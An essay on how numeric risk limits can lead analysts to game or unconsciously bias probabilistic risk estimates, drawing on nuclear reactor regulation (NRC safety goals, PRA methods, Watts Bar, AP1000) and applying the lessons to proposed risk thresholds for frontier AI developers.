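# Gaming and motivated estimation under numeric risk limits

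## Numeric risk limits and how a risk estimate is made

A numeric risk limit is a stated maximum for the probability or frequency of a given harm from an activity. A well-known example, used by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian reactors, is that a reactor should have less than one chance in 10,000 per year of damaging its core. To check whether an activity stays within such a limit, an analyst has to estimate the risk, and the analyst often works for the organisation that the limit constrains. If the estimate is too high, the organisation can lower it by making the activity safer, or the analyst can lower it by changing the calculation.

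*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) describes core damage as a state in which the reactor's fuel has deteriorated so far that the radioactive material coming off it could seriously affect public health if it escaped. Core damage is less severe than a meltdown, but a meltdown may follow quickly. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the fuel began to melt about 40 minutes after the first damage. The core damage frequency is the estimated number of such accidents per reactor-year, which is one reactor running for one year. A hundred reactors exactly at the NRC's figure would together have one such accident per century on average.

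In 1986, the NRC's commissioners based their basic safety goals on health. For people living near a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risks of sudden death that Americans already face, and the plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of fatal cancer. Checking those goals requires tracing radiation to the people it might harm, so the agency's staff use core damage frequency as an easier substitute. The figure of 1 in 10,000 dates to a 1980 proposal by the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

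The figure is a goal, not a legal limit. In *SECY-89-102*, the Commission's secretary, Chilk (1990), reported that the commissioners considered it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" but refused to make such figures licensing requirements because the estimates were still too uncertain. The distinction matters less in practice. In a memo attached to *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Callan, 1998), the NRC's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, observed that the agency already treated the figure as a de facto fundamental goal, and that several operating plants did not meet it according to their own studies. Plant owners also submit estimates when they want to change a licence, for instance to keep equipment out of service for longer. NRC staff then compare the plant's estimated total, and the increase the change would cause, with numerical guidelines. They also consider other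 factors, such as safety margins and layers of backup, but a low estimate clearly helps the owner's case.

### How analysts build the estimate

The method behind these figures is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates the risk of a complex system by listing accident sequences and multiplying and adding their probabilities. The NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear plants.

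Analysts begin with an initiating event, a disturbance such as a broken pipe, a fire, an earthquake or the loss of outside electricity, and estimate how often it happens. They then draw an event tree, which forks at each safeguard that could stop the trouble: either the safeguard works or it fails. Every path through the forks is an accident sequence. To get its frequency, they multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each fork along the path, taking each probability on the assumption that everything earlier on the path has already happened. Finally they add up all the sequences that end in core damage:

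core damage frequency = sum over sequences of (frequency of the initiating event × probability that the safeguards then fail)

Lochbaum (2016), in *PRA Nuclear Power Safety*, drew a small tree of this kind for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. The initiating event is the loss of feedwater, the normal supply of water to the reactor. Any one of five pump systems can make up the loss, so the core is damaged only if all five fail to do so. Lochbaum inflated the numbers to keep them readable, so they don't describe a real plant.

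| Pump system | Chance that it cannot supply enough water | Chance that it and all those above it fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Control rod drive | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Reactor core isolation cooling | 0.26 | 0.247 |
| High pressure coolant injection | 0.12 | 0.030 |
| Core spray | 0.32 | 0.0095 |
| Residual heat removal | 0.28 | 0.0027 |

The last figure, 0.0027, is the probability of core damage once the feedwater is lost. To turn it into a frequency, an analyst needs to know how often the feedwater is lost. If that happens once in thirty years, this tree contributes 0.0027 ÷ 30, or about 0.9 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which would be just inside the NRC's goal if nothing else could go wrong. If a second engineer, looking at the same records, puts the failure chance of the reactor core isolation cooling system at 0.35 instead of 0.26, the contribution rises to 1.2 in 10,000 and the plant misses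 the goal. The risk has risen by only a third, but that is enough to exceed the limit because the first estimate was already close to it. Lochbaum reasonably uses the same change as an example of an impairment with little effect on the overall risk.

Analysts get a number like 0.26 from a fault tree, which starts with the failure of a whole system and works down to the part failures that could cause it. Lochbaum lists six conditions that the reactor core isolation cooling system needs: a steam valve must open and stay open, a second valve must regulate the steam, the pool that absorbs the exhaust steam must stay cool enough, a suction valve must open, a flow meter must send an accurate signal, and an injection valve must let the water through. The steam valve itself needs an electronic signal to open, freedom to move, and no false signal to close. Losing any one of the six conditions stops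 the pump, so their failure probabilities roughly add. If each fails independently one time in a hundred, the pump fails about six times in a hundred. Where a part has a backup, both must fail, so the probabilities multiply. At the bottom of the tree are failure rates for single valves, pumps and switches, which have long operating records.

Multiplication produces the very small numbers, and it is also the step that most needs checking. Multiplying 0.32 by 0.28 for the last two rows of the table is right only if the two failures are independent. Suppose every fault that stops the residual heat removal pumps, such as a dead power supply, also stops the core spray pumps. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safety parts that analysts had assumed would fail independently. The chance of losing both is then 0.28 instead of 0.09, and the plant's estimate triples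 even though no part has become less reliable.

Lochbaum warns that an analyst who draws a tree for each event and adds the results may count the same accident twice. For example, losing outside power also stops the feedwater, so the same accident can appear in the trees for both events. A full PRA contains thousands of sequences.

### Why nobody can simply count

None of this would be necessary for common accidents, whose frequency can be estimated from past records, as insurers do with car crashes. But American commercial reactors of the present general type have had only one core damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. Siu and colleagues use that record to estimate a frequency of about 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a 90 percent range of 0.1 to 8 in 10,000. The NRC's goal lies inside that range, so the record is too short to show whether the fleet meets it.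 Showing from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. A hundred reactors would need 300 years to accumulate that much experience, and they would be rebuilt several times during that period.

Estimating risk from past accidents also requires judgement. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, several authors calculated core damage frequencies from the world's accident record. Siu and colleagues collected these figures, which range from 1 to 20 per 10,000 reactor-years. Much of the spread comes from differences in which accidents and reactors were counted. Cochran included 11 accidents in 14,400 reactor-years, while Kaiser included three, treating the three damaged reactors at Fukushima as one event. The highest figure comes from counting only reactors of the Fukushima type. Siu and colleagues,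 who wrote for the NRC, object to all such figures because they treat every reactor as identical and unchanging, although designs and sites differ and plants have improved after accidents. The objection is sound, but it also favours PRA, which gives lower estimates. Recent PRAs for 61 American reactors gave between 0.04 and 1 per 10,000 reactor-years, with a median of about 0.5.

Analysts compute the risk plant by plant and must use judgement at every stage. They decide which initiating events to include. Early studies largely left out reactors that were shut down or running at low power, until French analysts found around 1990 that the risk in those conditions could be comparable to that at full power. Analysts must also judge how operators will behave in an emergency that no operator has faced. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, remarks in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that fault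 trees gave realistic odds only with enough data and with engineers imaginative enough to think of the important ways a plant could fail. Operating records cover valves quite well, but not accident sequences that nobody thought of.

Even after finishing an analysis, an analyst must choose which number to report. Siu and colleagues describe a plant whose core damage frequency lies, with 90 percent probability, between 1 and 100 in a million. With the usual bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, the most likely value is 1.4 in a million, the median is 10 and the mean is 27. The mean is about twenty times the most likely value, yet both correctly describe the same analysis. NRC guidance calls for the mean, which settles this choice but leaves many others open. Modelling freedom here means the set of defensible choices an analyst can make that lead to different numbers.

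### Gaming, motivated estimation and honest error

Take the cooling system from Lochbaum's tree again, and suppose that 0.35 was the better figure but the report to the regulator has 0.26.

The analyst may have known that the evidence favoured 0.35 and written 0.26 because it brought the plant under the goal. That would be gaming, which means deliberately choosing methods or inputs so that a measured or estimated number meets a limit. An analyst can do this without stating anything false, by picking whichever of two defensible figures gives the desired result.

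Or the analyst may have seen a total above the goal, gone back over the inputs that pushed it up, found a respectable reason to discard two old pump failures, and never searched as hard for failures that the records had missed. This analyst believes the 0.26 is right. It is still motivated estimation, meaning an estimate shifted towards a wanted answer, whether or not the analyst is aware of it. This can happen even within ordinary good practice. Siu and colleagues describe how analysts often start with pessimistic assumptions and then refine the scenarios that appear important, which is a sensible way to save effort. But somebody has to decide when to stop refining, and it is tempting to stop when the total drops below the limit.

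The analyst may also have misread a maintenance log. An honest error like this can be as large and as dangerous as a motivated one, but it doesn't tend to bring the estimate closer to the limit, and it would have happened wherever the limit was set. Some known errors overstated the risk, which no plant owner would have wanted. For example, the experts who supplied the frequencies of initiating events for early PRAs put them higher than later statistics did.

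The regulator sees only the 0.26, so all three cases look the same from outside. A single estimate is therefore very weak evidence of motive. Useful evidence has to come from many estimates that lean the same way, estimates that change when the stakes change, or records of how people made their choices. A falling estimate does not by itself show anything improper, since the owner may have installed a better pump.

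### Limits on AI

AI developers have mostly set thresholds for capability rather than risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys the safety frameworks of the industry body's members, who then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These frameworks are published policies for dealing with the most severe dangers. They rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in an AI model at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. A typical threshold is the ability to help people with little training make a known chemical weapon. A company can test for that without estimating how likely an attack is or how many people it would kill. The Forum describes AI risk estimates as "more qualitative" than those in nuclear engineering and says the numbers that do exist often come from consulting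 experts.

Some researchers want a limit on the risk itself. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies against practices from older high-risk industries. By their standard, a company should first state the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, and then use a risk model to work out which capabilities call for which safeguards. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining such a tolerance. Many wrote of "severe" or "acceptable" risk without defining a measurable condition. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, likewise found that emerging practice in AI often departs from established risk management.

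So far, the law has not set a numeric risk limit. Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to write and publish their own framework, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. As Stelling and colleagues describe them, neither obligation includes a maximum probability of catastrophe.

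Nuclear regulation has begun to give applicants some say over the risk limit as well as the risk estimate. Under Part 53, the NRC's 2026 rules for new reactors, applicants propose their own measures of risk and their own targets, as the law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains. The text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires the targets to be "acceptable to" the NRC and to "provide an appropriate level of safety". The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticizes the rules for containing no single standard of "safe enough".

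If a regulator set a maximum probability of AI catastrophe, developers would have to produce an estimate that is harder to make than a probabilistic risk assessment of a reactor, because they wouldn't have decades of failure records for parts such as valves to base it on. Some of the resulting estimates would certainly be wrong. People disagree about whether the limit would make them less trustworthy than they would be without one. An analyst with no limit to meet has less reason to want a low number, but may also have no fixed method to follow and no reviewer who cares how the number was produced.

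## The case that numeric limits distort the estimates

Critics of numeric limits first point out that reactor manufacturers and plant owners, who have money at stake in the result, carry out most of the analyses behind the NRC's rulings. In *Myths about nuclear reliability, radiation, and markets*, a contribution to a debate on nuclear power, the philosopher Shrader-Frechette (2011) cites James Madison's warning that "No man is allowed to be a judge in his own cause". The critics' argument works even if nobody lies, provided that analysts have enough modelling freedom to change the estimate and run little risk that anyone will later find it wrong.

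Some researchers who see promise in risk limits for AI share the worry. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend such limits as one guide to decisions, but warn that they "may create an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates". For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society in September and October 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, the experts rated the concern that companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold at 1.44, and the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set at 1.54, the second-highest result in the survey. In their summary, Schuett and colleagues write that companies may underestimate risks "intentionally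 or unintentionally", which covers both gaming and motivated estimation.

The survey measures what experts expect. AI companies had set limits on capability rather than risk, so the experts had no cases of risk limits to draw on. They were also agreeing with a worry that the questionnaire had suggested to them.

### Why a wrong estimate would go unnoticed

An owner's interest in a low number matters more when bad estimates can go undetected for a long time, as Downer and Ramana (2020) argue they can with reactors in *Empires built on sand*. People trust engineers because most engineering claims are soon tested in use, such as the claim that a bridge will stand or a car will start. Reactor accidents are too rare for that, so an estimate rests on tests of parts, models of how the parts interact, and assumptions about earthquakes, corrosion and operators over several decades. Anyone who claims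 one accident in a million reactor-years is also claiming that almost all of these tests, models and assumptions are right. Downer and Ramana point out that being 99.9999999 percent certain that a reactor won't fail would be nearly meaningless if experts were only 80 percent certain of that figure.

They add that a reason to doubt the risk estimate is also a reason to doubt the reactor, because its designers work from the same knowledge as the people who assess it. If the engineers have misunderstood how a steel vessel corrodes, the mistake makes the estimate too low and the vessel too weak.

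Westinghouse calculated that its AP1000 reactor would have one core melt in about 2.4 million reactor-years. If a hundred of these reactors ran for forty years, there would almost certainly be no core melt if Westinghouse is right, and there would still be an 85 percent chance of none if the true rate were a hundred times higher.

The AP1000's emergency cooling depends on its shield building, a concrete outer shell with a large water tank in the roof. About 60 percent of the shell consists of factory-made sections with widely spaced steel ties. In a test, these sections were more brittle than the American Concrete Institute's code allows, and Westinghouse lacked the facilities to complete another test that the code prescribes. John Ma, a structural engineer who had been at the NRC since its founding, filed a formal objection. The agency replied that the code was not written with such sections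 in mind, that computer simulations could replace the missing test, and that the code was not mandatory. Ma answered that a new kind of structure called for more caution, and that Westinghouse's software was designed for more regular buildings. The NRC ultimately said it had no basis for rejecting the simulations without specific information that they were materially wrong.

Shrader-Frechette calls this kind of reasoning an appeal to ignorance. She found it in the US Department of Energy's 1992 assessment of Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed burial site for the country's most radioactive waste. The assessors treated the failure to prove the site unsuitable as support for their finding. When doubters bear the burden of proof, every question nobody can answer counts in the applicant's favour.

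Downer and Ramana suggest that regulators and engineers with similar careers and sympathies come to read ambiguous rules in the same way. That would be motivated estimation by a whole profession, and no single analyst would need to feel pressure. This is subtler than regulatory capture as people usually describe it, in which the regulator knowingly serves the industry. Downer and Ramana say they don't mean to imply that reactor experts are corrupt or incompetent.

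The argument is convincing about how long an error could stay hidden, but less convincing about whether the error would make the estimate too low. An estimate that nobody can check could also be too high, so the claim that it is too low depends on the interests of the people who made it. The AP1000 is also a poor example of an estimate lowered to meet a limit. Its claimed core melt frequency is more than two hundred times lower than the NRC's goal, so Westinghouse could have conceded a great deal to Ma and still met the goal.

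### How an analyst can bring the number down

The simplest way to lower a risk estimate is to leave a scenario out, because the total is a sum over scenarios. Lochbaum (2000), in *Failing the Grade*, examined the risk studies that American plant owners had sent to the NRC in the early 1990s. The studies assumed that plants had no design errors, although owners had reported 3,540 of them between 1985 and 1994, almost one a day. When the NRC's chairman asked about this in 1999, the agency's head of research, Ashok Thadani, said that a plant either has a design problem or doesn't, so analysts can't treat the problem as a random event with a probability. That is a weak excuse, because analysts can estimate how many plants have a flaw without knowing which ones. The studies also assumed that the reactor pressure vessel, the steel container around the core, would never break. According to Lochbaum,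 they assumed this because no emergency system could cope with a break.

Sometimes a limit's wording leaves out a serious scenario. A limit on core damage doesn't cover the pools where nuclear plants keep used fuel, although Lochbaum cites government research in which an accident there could kill tens of thousands of people. Koessler and colleagues say that with AI, too, somebody has to decide which scenarios a limit covers before anyone can set an acceptable level of risk. They expect early risk models to include only a few scenarios.

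Assuming independence can make an even larger difference. Boiling water reactors have a backup system that injects a liquid to stop the nuclear reaction if the control rods fail. It has two pumps and needs only one. One owner, Pennsylvania Power & Light, put the chance that the system would fail when needed at 1 in 16,666. If failure of both pumps were the only way to lose the system, and the pumps failed independently, each would have to fail about once in 129 attempts. But suppose that one in ten of those failures came from a cause that stopped both pumps. The system would then fail about once in 1,200 attempts, roughly fourteen times as often. (The 1975 Reactor Safety Study handled partial dependence with a compromise formula, the square-root model.)

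Lochbaum calculated that if the owner's figure held for all 35 American boiling water reactors, routine tests would find one failure of the system every 40 to 119 years. In a quick search of the NRC's files, he found three reports from 1996 to 1998 of plants where the whole system had been out of action, including one from the same owner. At another plant, a severed pipe had disabled it for at least 13 years. Three reports are too few to establish a new failure rate, and a system can be "inoperable" under the licence and still be of some use, but the reports are hard to reconcile with a figure of 1 in 16,666.

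An analyst can also choose the data that produce a lower risk estimate. Machine parts tend to fail often when new, rarely in mid-life, and often again when they wear out. Lochbaum found that most of the studies used the low mid-life failure rate for a part's whole life, as NRC trainers acknowledged to the agency's managers in 1998.

Accident counts can also change a lot when the person counting has a conclusion in mind. In *Fukushima, Flawed Epistemology, and Black-Swan Events* (2011), Shrader-Frechette accuses supporters of nuclear power of trimming the data by counting only "major" meltdowns, a word they never define, or only those at reactors owned by utilities. She lists 26 core melts, five of them in the United States, and divides the 26 by the world's 442 power reactors to get a 6 percent chance of a melt. Her estimate is no better than the counts she criticizes, because eight of the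 melts happened on Soviet submarines and others in experimental reactors, none of which are among the 442, and she ignores how many years each reactor ran.

Whether a plant meets a numeric limit can depend on whether the analyst reports the mean or the median, even if the analysis is the same. For the plant that Siu and colleagues described, the median of 10 in a million would meet a limit of 20 in a million, but the mean of 27 would exceed it. The NRC's guidance specifies which figure to report. A limit on "the estimated risk" would let an analyst report only the more convenient figure, and readers couldn't tell that another was available. Shrader-Frechette complains of a related omission at Yucca Mountain, where experts often gave their judgements without limits of error.

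Splitting a risk into parts can get it under a limit that applies to each part separately. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year for each way an AI model might help someone carry out a mass killing. Five routes at 0.8 in 10,000 each would all pass, though together they come to 4 in 10,000. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues opposed a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67) and wanted separate ones for different types of harm, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22). Separate thresholds are sensible because deaths and dollars can't simply be added, but somebody has to draw the boundaries, and the more finely they divide the risk, the more easily each part passes. The NRC limits this for reactors by checking each plant's total risk.

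### Refining only while the answer is too high

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, first calculated a core damage frequency of 1 in 3,030 per year for its Watts Bar reactor, more than three times the NRC's goal. It later recalculated the figure as 1 in 12,500, just inside the goal. Lochbaum implies that the company just erased the number it didn't like, but he doesn't say which inputs it changed. The first study may have been too pessimistic, since the second figure was closer to the 1 in 26,525 that the company had calculated for Sequoyah, a plant of similar design. The timing is still suspicious because the company had a strong reason to look for pessimistic assumptions after getting 1 in 3,030, and would have had much less reason to look for optimistic ones if the first answer had been 1 in 12,500.

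This habit can distort the result even if every model is defensible and none is biased. Suppose that the true risk is twice the limit. Each model's error is lognormal, which means that its natural logarithm follows a bell curve, here centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.4. A model is then as likely to be too high as too low, and about two thirds of models land within a factor of four of the truth. The plant described by Siu and colleagues has the same spread, and the change at Watts Bar was about one standard deviation. To fall under the limit, a model has to give less than half the true risk:

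chance that one model passes = chance that a standard bell-curve value is below ln(0.5) ÷ 1.4 = −0.495, which is 31 percent

The analyst builds models one at a time until one passes. The chance that five models all fail is 0.69^5, or 16 percent, so at least one passes 84 percent of the time. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for a safer activity, whose true risk is half the limit.

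| Models the analyst is willing to try | Chance of a pass if the true risk is twice the limit | Chance of a pass if the true risk is half the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 69% |
| 2 | 52% | 90% |
| 3 | 67% | 97% |
| 5 | 84% | 99.7% |

The safe activity is more than twice as likely to pass as the dangerous one if the analyst builds one model, but only about 1.2 times as likely if the analyst can build up to five, so the regulator learns very little from a pass. The problem is that the analyst stops at the first model that passes, not that there are five models. If the analyst always built all five and reported their geometric mean (the average taken on a logarithmic scale), the dangerous activity would pass only 13 percent of the time.

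The figure of 84 percent assumes that the five errors are independent, meaning that one model's error gives no information about the others. Real models of the same plant share failure records, software and omissions. If the errors were identical, the chance with five models would be 31 percent, the same as with one. If half of the variance in each error came from a shared source, the chance would be about 65 percent.

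The chance of a false pass also depends on how widely estimates vary, and the evidence on that is mixed. Callaway and Wolf Creek, two plants built from the same blueprints, reported flood risks for the same electrical room that differed tenfold. But at Indian Point in New York, where two similar reactors had different owners who used different methods, the total risks differed by only 27 percent. With a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1.4, one model would pass 8 percent of the time, and at least one of five would pass 35 percent of the time. This is less alarming, but trying five models instead of one would still more than quadruple the chance of a false pass.

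### Why a pass-or-fail line strengthens the incentive

A reactor with a core damage frequency of 1.01 in 10,000 is hardly more dangerous than one with 0.99 in 10,000. If the owner's costs rose smoothly with the estimate, lowering it by 2 percent would save very little. With a strict limit of 1 in 10,000, the same reduction may determine whether the plant can run. The temptation to adjust an estimate is therefore greatest when it is slightly above the limit, because a small, defensible change is enough and revising the analysis usually costs far less than installing another pump. An owner whose estimate is already well below the limit gains nothing by lowering it further.

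A numeric limit also shifts the argument from how much risk is acceptable to how the risk is calculated. Koessler and colleagues observe that a limit fixed in advance stops a company from deciding that a risk is acceptable after it has seen the estimate. The company can then get the answer it wants only by influencing the estimate, which is harder for outsiders to follow. Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, told iWatch News in 2011 that rules based on risk calculations and rules that prescribe equipment could be equivalent if dispassionate analysts did the work, but that in practice the calculations were "more flexible and more difficult to criticize". Alexander Marion of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, replied that no method predicts perfectly and that this one gives a reasonably good estimate.

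For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions about AI without settling them. The surveyed experts were evenly balanced on a strict rule against releasing models over the limit, with an average score of 0.00. Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to the unreliability of current estimates.

### What would refute this view

The critics' claims about how analysts behave are easier to test than their claim that the estimates are too low. The AP1000 reactor could be a hundred times more dangerous than claimed and still run for a long time without an accident. If the critics are right about analysts, estimates should cluster just below a limit, with a gap just above it. Owners should reopen their analyses more often after a high estimate than after a low one, and the revisions should mostly lower the estimate. Teams with nothing at stake should get higher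 numbers than the owners do for the same plant.

The view that numeric limits distort estimates would be wrong, however much freedom analysts have in principle, if estimates spread smoothly across the limit, owners corrected their optimistic errors as readily as their pessimistic ones, and outside teams' estimates were lower than the owners' as often as higher. The most direct test is to compare similar organisations, such as banks or reactor owners, when a limit binds some of them and not others. Lower estimates from those close to the limit would support the critics only if their actual risk had not also fallen.

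## The case that numbers make bias easier to catch

Defenders of numeric estimates reply that analysts who decline to calculate a risk still make the same choices, but without showing them. An engineer who calls a reactor "acceptably safe" has also judged how often pipes break and whether pumps fail together, but readers cannot see those judgements to dispute them. A reader of Lochbaum's event tree can replace 0.26 with 0.35 and see that the plant then misses the NRC's goal.

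Lochbaum's attack on the plant owners' risk studies is good evidence for this view. He could object that the studies left out design errors because that assumption was visible in them, and he could test the claimed failure rate of 1 in 16,666 for a backup shutdown system because the owner had given a specific figure. If the owner had only called the system "highly reliable", reports that such systems had been out of action would not have contradicted the claim.

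### Apostolakis's defence

*How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003) answered common criticisms of the method and cited Lochbaum's report as an example of the doubts that citizen groups raise. Apostolakis was a professor at MIT and sat on the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, so he was defending a method he had helped to oversee.

Apostolakis begins with what engineers did before they had risk assessments. They imagined a failure, asked what it would lead to, and added a backup or a wider safety margin if the answer looked unacceptable, without knowing how much this reduced the chance of an accident. A plant that met the resulting requirements posed no "undue risk", a phrase nobody defined with a number. He points out that this approach also depends on probabilities, because an engineer who thinks one backup is enough must believe that both systems will rarely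 fail together.

Some of those unstated beliefs turned out to be wrong. Nuclear engineers had assumed that severe core damage was extremely rare. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put it at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, much higher than they expected. It also identified an important route by which radioactive material could bypass the containment building. Engineers using an older method had listed 313 ways the space shuttle's auxiliary power units could fail and marked 106 as critical. A quantitative study then found that 20 scenarios accounted for 99 percent of the risk that these units would cause the loss of the crew or vehicle. Two of those scenarios were not among the 106.

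Flight experience refuted an old numeric estimate of the space shuttle's risk, which it could not have done to a statement that the shuttle was very safe. Old studies apparently put the chance of disaster as low as 1 in 100,000 flights, but by 2003 two shuttles had been lost in 113. If the old figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been less than one in a million. Critics often cite the shuttle against quantitative risk assessment. Apostolakis answers that an early quantitative assessment gave a range of 1 in 230 to 1 in 76, and he doubts that the older studies had faced rigorous review. The losses fit that range far better, since the chance of two or more in 113 flights is 9 percent at 1 in 230 and 44 percent at 1 in 76.

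He rejects the complaint that the results are too uncertain to be useful, arguing that the uncertainty is there whether or not anyone calculates the risk, and that a calculation at least shows where it lies. Critics also complain that analysts care only about the final number. He replies that he knows many analysts and none who work that way, and that experienced ones grow more suspicious as the reported probability falls. This is one insider's impression of his colleagues, and it is limited evidence of what an analyst does when an employer needs a low number.

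Apostolakis accepts that risk assessments handle some things badly or not at all, including software failures, a poor safety culture and operators who make an accident worse. He also lists design errors, Lochbaum's main complaint, but cites an NRC study which found that only 1 percent of the design violations that plants reported in 1998 had any safety significance. If the same share held for the 3,540 design errors that Lochbaum counted over a decade, about 35 would have mattered for safety, compared with zero in the owners' studies.

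This defence is weak as an argument for numeric limits because its best examples come from studies that had no limit to meet. The Reactor Safety Study came out eleven years before the NRC adopted its safety goals, and NASA had no guidelines on which numbers were acceptable. Apostolakis himself insists that decisions should be "risk-informed, not risk-based", with the traditional requirements largely intact. He describes industries as first distrusting risk assessment, then using it to find hazards they had missed, and finally using it to relax rules that seem to add little safety. American nuclear regulation reached the last stage in 1998. After that, a low estimate could save an owner money, whereas earlier risk studies had mostly given owners reasons to spend it.

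### The estimate behind "sufficient"

AI companies' safety frameworks contain few risk estimates for anyone to check. SaferAI, which rates those frameworks, argues in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that the companies are making such estimates anyway. A company that calls its safeguards sufficient for a given level of capability has in effect judged how likely a disaster is and decided that the risk is acceptable.

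SaferAI illustrates this with a kind of conversation its staff say they have often had about the third of the "AI safety levels" in Anthropic's policy. One person thinks models at that level are too dangerous, because a certain kind of attack could kill more than a million people and is quite likely despite the safeguards. The other disagrees and puts the chance at about 5 percent. Asked whether 5 percent is acceptable, the second person says yes, since it can't be brought much lower and holding back would be at least as risky. Giving a number makes it clear that the two disagree about the odds, though they had seemed to be arguing about safeguards. They may also disagree about what odds a company is entitled to accept. Testing the model more thoroughly could help resolve the disagreement about the odds, but not the one about which odds are acceptable.

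SaferAI overstates the point slightly. A company might release a model because a competitor has released a similar one, without anyone having a probability in mind. Outsiders could then infer from the release only that the company treats the risk as tolerable. A company that thinks the chance of disaster is one in a million could make the same decision as one that thinks it is 5 percent and doesn't mind. This is still a good reason to ask for the numbers, because the public would want to know which kind of company it is dealing with.

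In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues quote one company's threshold for cyber-attacks. A model reaches it when it gives enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is how much access to an AI model increases a person's chance of causing harm. The company never defines "severe". Stelling and colleagues accept that the science is immature, but say the company should state the tolerance it uses now, since it will be using one whether or not it says so.

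A numeric forecast is also easier to test against events than a verbal one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025), SaferAI's account of its own modelling method, gives the example of a forecast that AI will multiply the damage from cyber-attacks by ten. If recorded damage stays flat, something is wrong with the model, whereas a forecast that damage will rise "significantly" could be defended after almost any result. This test works for cyber-attacks because many happen every year. For a catastrophe that has never happened, critics have to look for errors in the calculation itself.

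### Who can read the calculation

Outsiders often can't check a risk estimate for bias, because only the total is public. Readers of Lochbaum's account of Watts Bar, for example, can't tell whether the Tennessee Valley Authority corrected a mistake or made one when it lowered its estimate. AI risk estimates can be even harder to check, because a detailed model of how a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen might be dangerous to publish.

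Even with full access, specialists need a long time to check a study with thousands of accident sequences. Apostolakis therefore says that nobody should base decisions on a risk assessment until independent experts have reviewed it. He reports that such reviews significantly affected the assessments of the first reactors, the International Space Station and an army incinerator for chemical weapons in Tooele, Utah. Reviewers also found serious errors in the Reactor Safety Study. His condition is sensible, but it means that a number is a safeguard only if somebody pays reviewers to check it and gives them access.

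The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed seem to have had similar priorities. Of the 98 statements, they agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56 on a scale from −2 to 2). The statement that thresholds should be numerical drew the largest share of neutral answers, 32 percent.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) suggest that AI developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They also warn that people tend to give too much weight to numbers, especially precise ones, even when their accuracy is doubtful. A reader who would have questioned "acceptably safe" may accept "3 in 100,000" because it looks like a measurement. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from a meeting of experts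 at Oxford, expect the pressure to cut corners to be worst for the most capable models, which are also the most dangerous. They think auditors and government mandates might reduce the problem without solving it.

Catching a bias also does not guarantee that anyone corrects it. John Ma raised precise objections to the AP1000's shield building, but the NRC accepted the simulations anyway.

### Settling the tolerance before the estimate

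The defence so far has concerned bias in estimating how large a risk is, but a company can also be biased about how much risk is tolerable. Suppose it privately regards a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe as the most it could justify. It then spends heavily on training a model, and an analyst accurately estimates the chance at 4 in 10,000. The company may decide that this is reasonable after all, given the model's medical benefits and the recklessness of its competitors.

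Here a numeric limit has its clearest advantage over a numeric estimate alone. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a limit fixed beforehand prevents this motivated reasoning about what is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to lower the estimate instead. In the example, the company can no longer change its mind about 4 in 10,000, so it asks the analyst to review the estimate.

Whether the exchange is worth making depends on the size of each bias. Suppose the company's tolerance has grown to t times the limit it would have named beforehand, and its estimate is too low by a factor of b. It goes ahead whenever the true risk divided by b is no more than t times the limit, so:

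highest true risk that the company accepts = t × b × the limit

The values in this table are invented.

| Situation | Growth in tolerance (t) | Estimate too low by (b) | Highest true risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed limit | 4 | 1.5 | 6 times the limit |
| Fixed limit, with outside reviewers | 1 | 2 | 2 times the limit |
| Fixed limit, with no reviewers | 1 | 10 | 10 times the limit |

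The fixed limit removes the first bias in both of the lower rows. It makes the public safer in one row and worse off in the other, depending on how far the analyst can push the estimate before somebody objects. A company with no limit might therefore take less risk than one with a strict limit and a compliant analyst.

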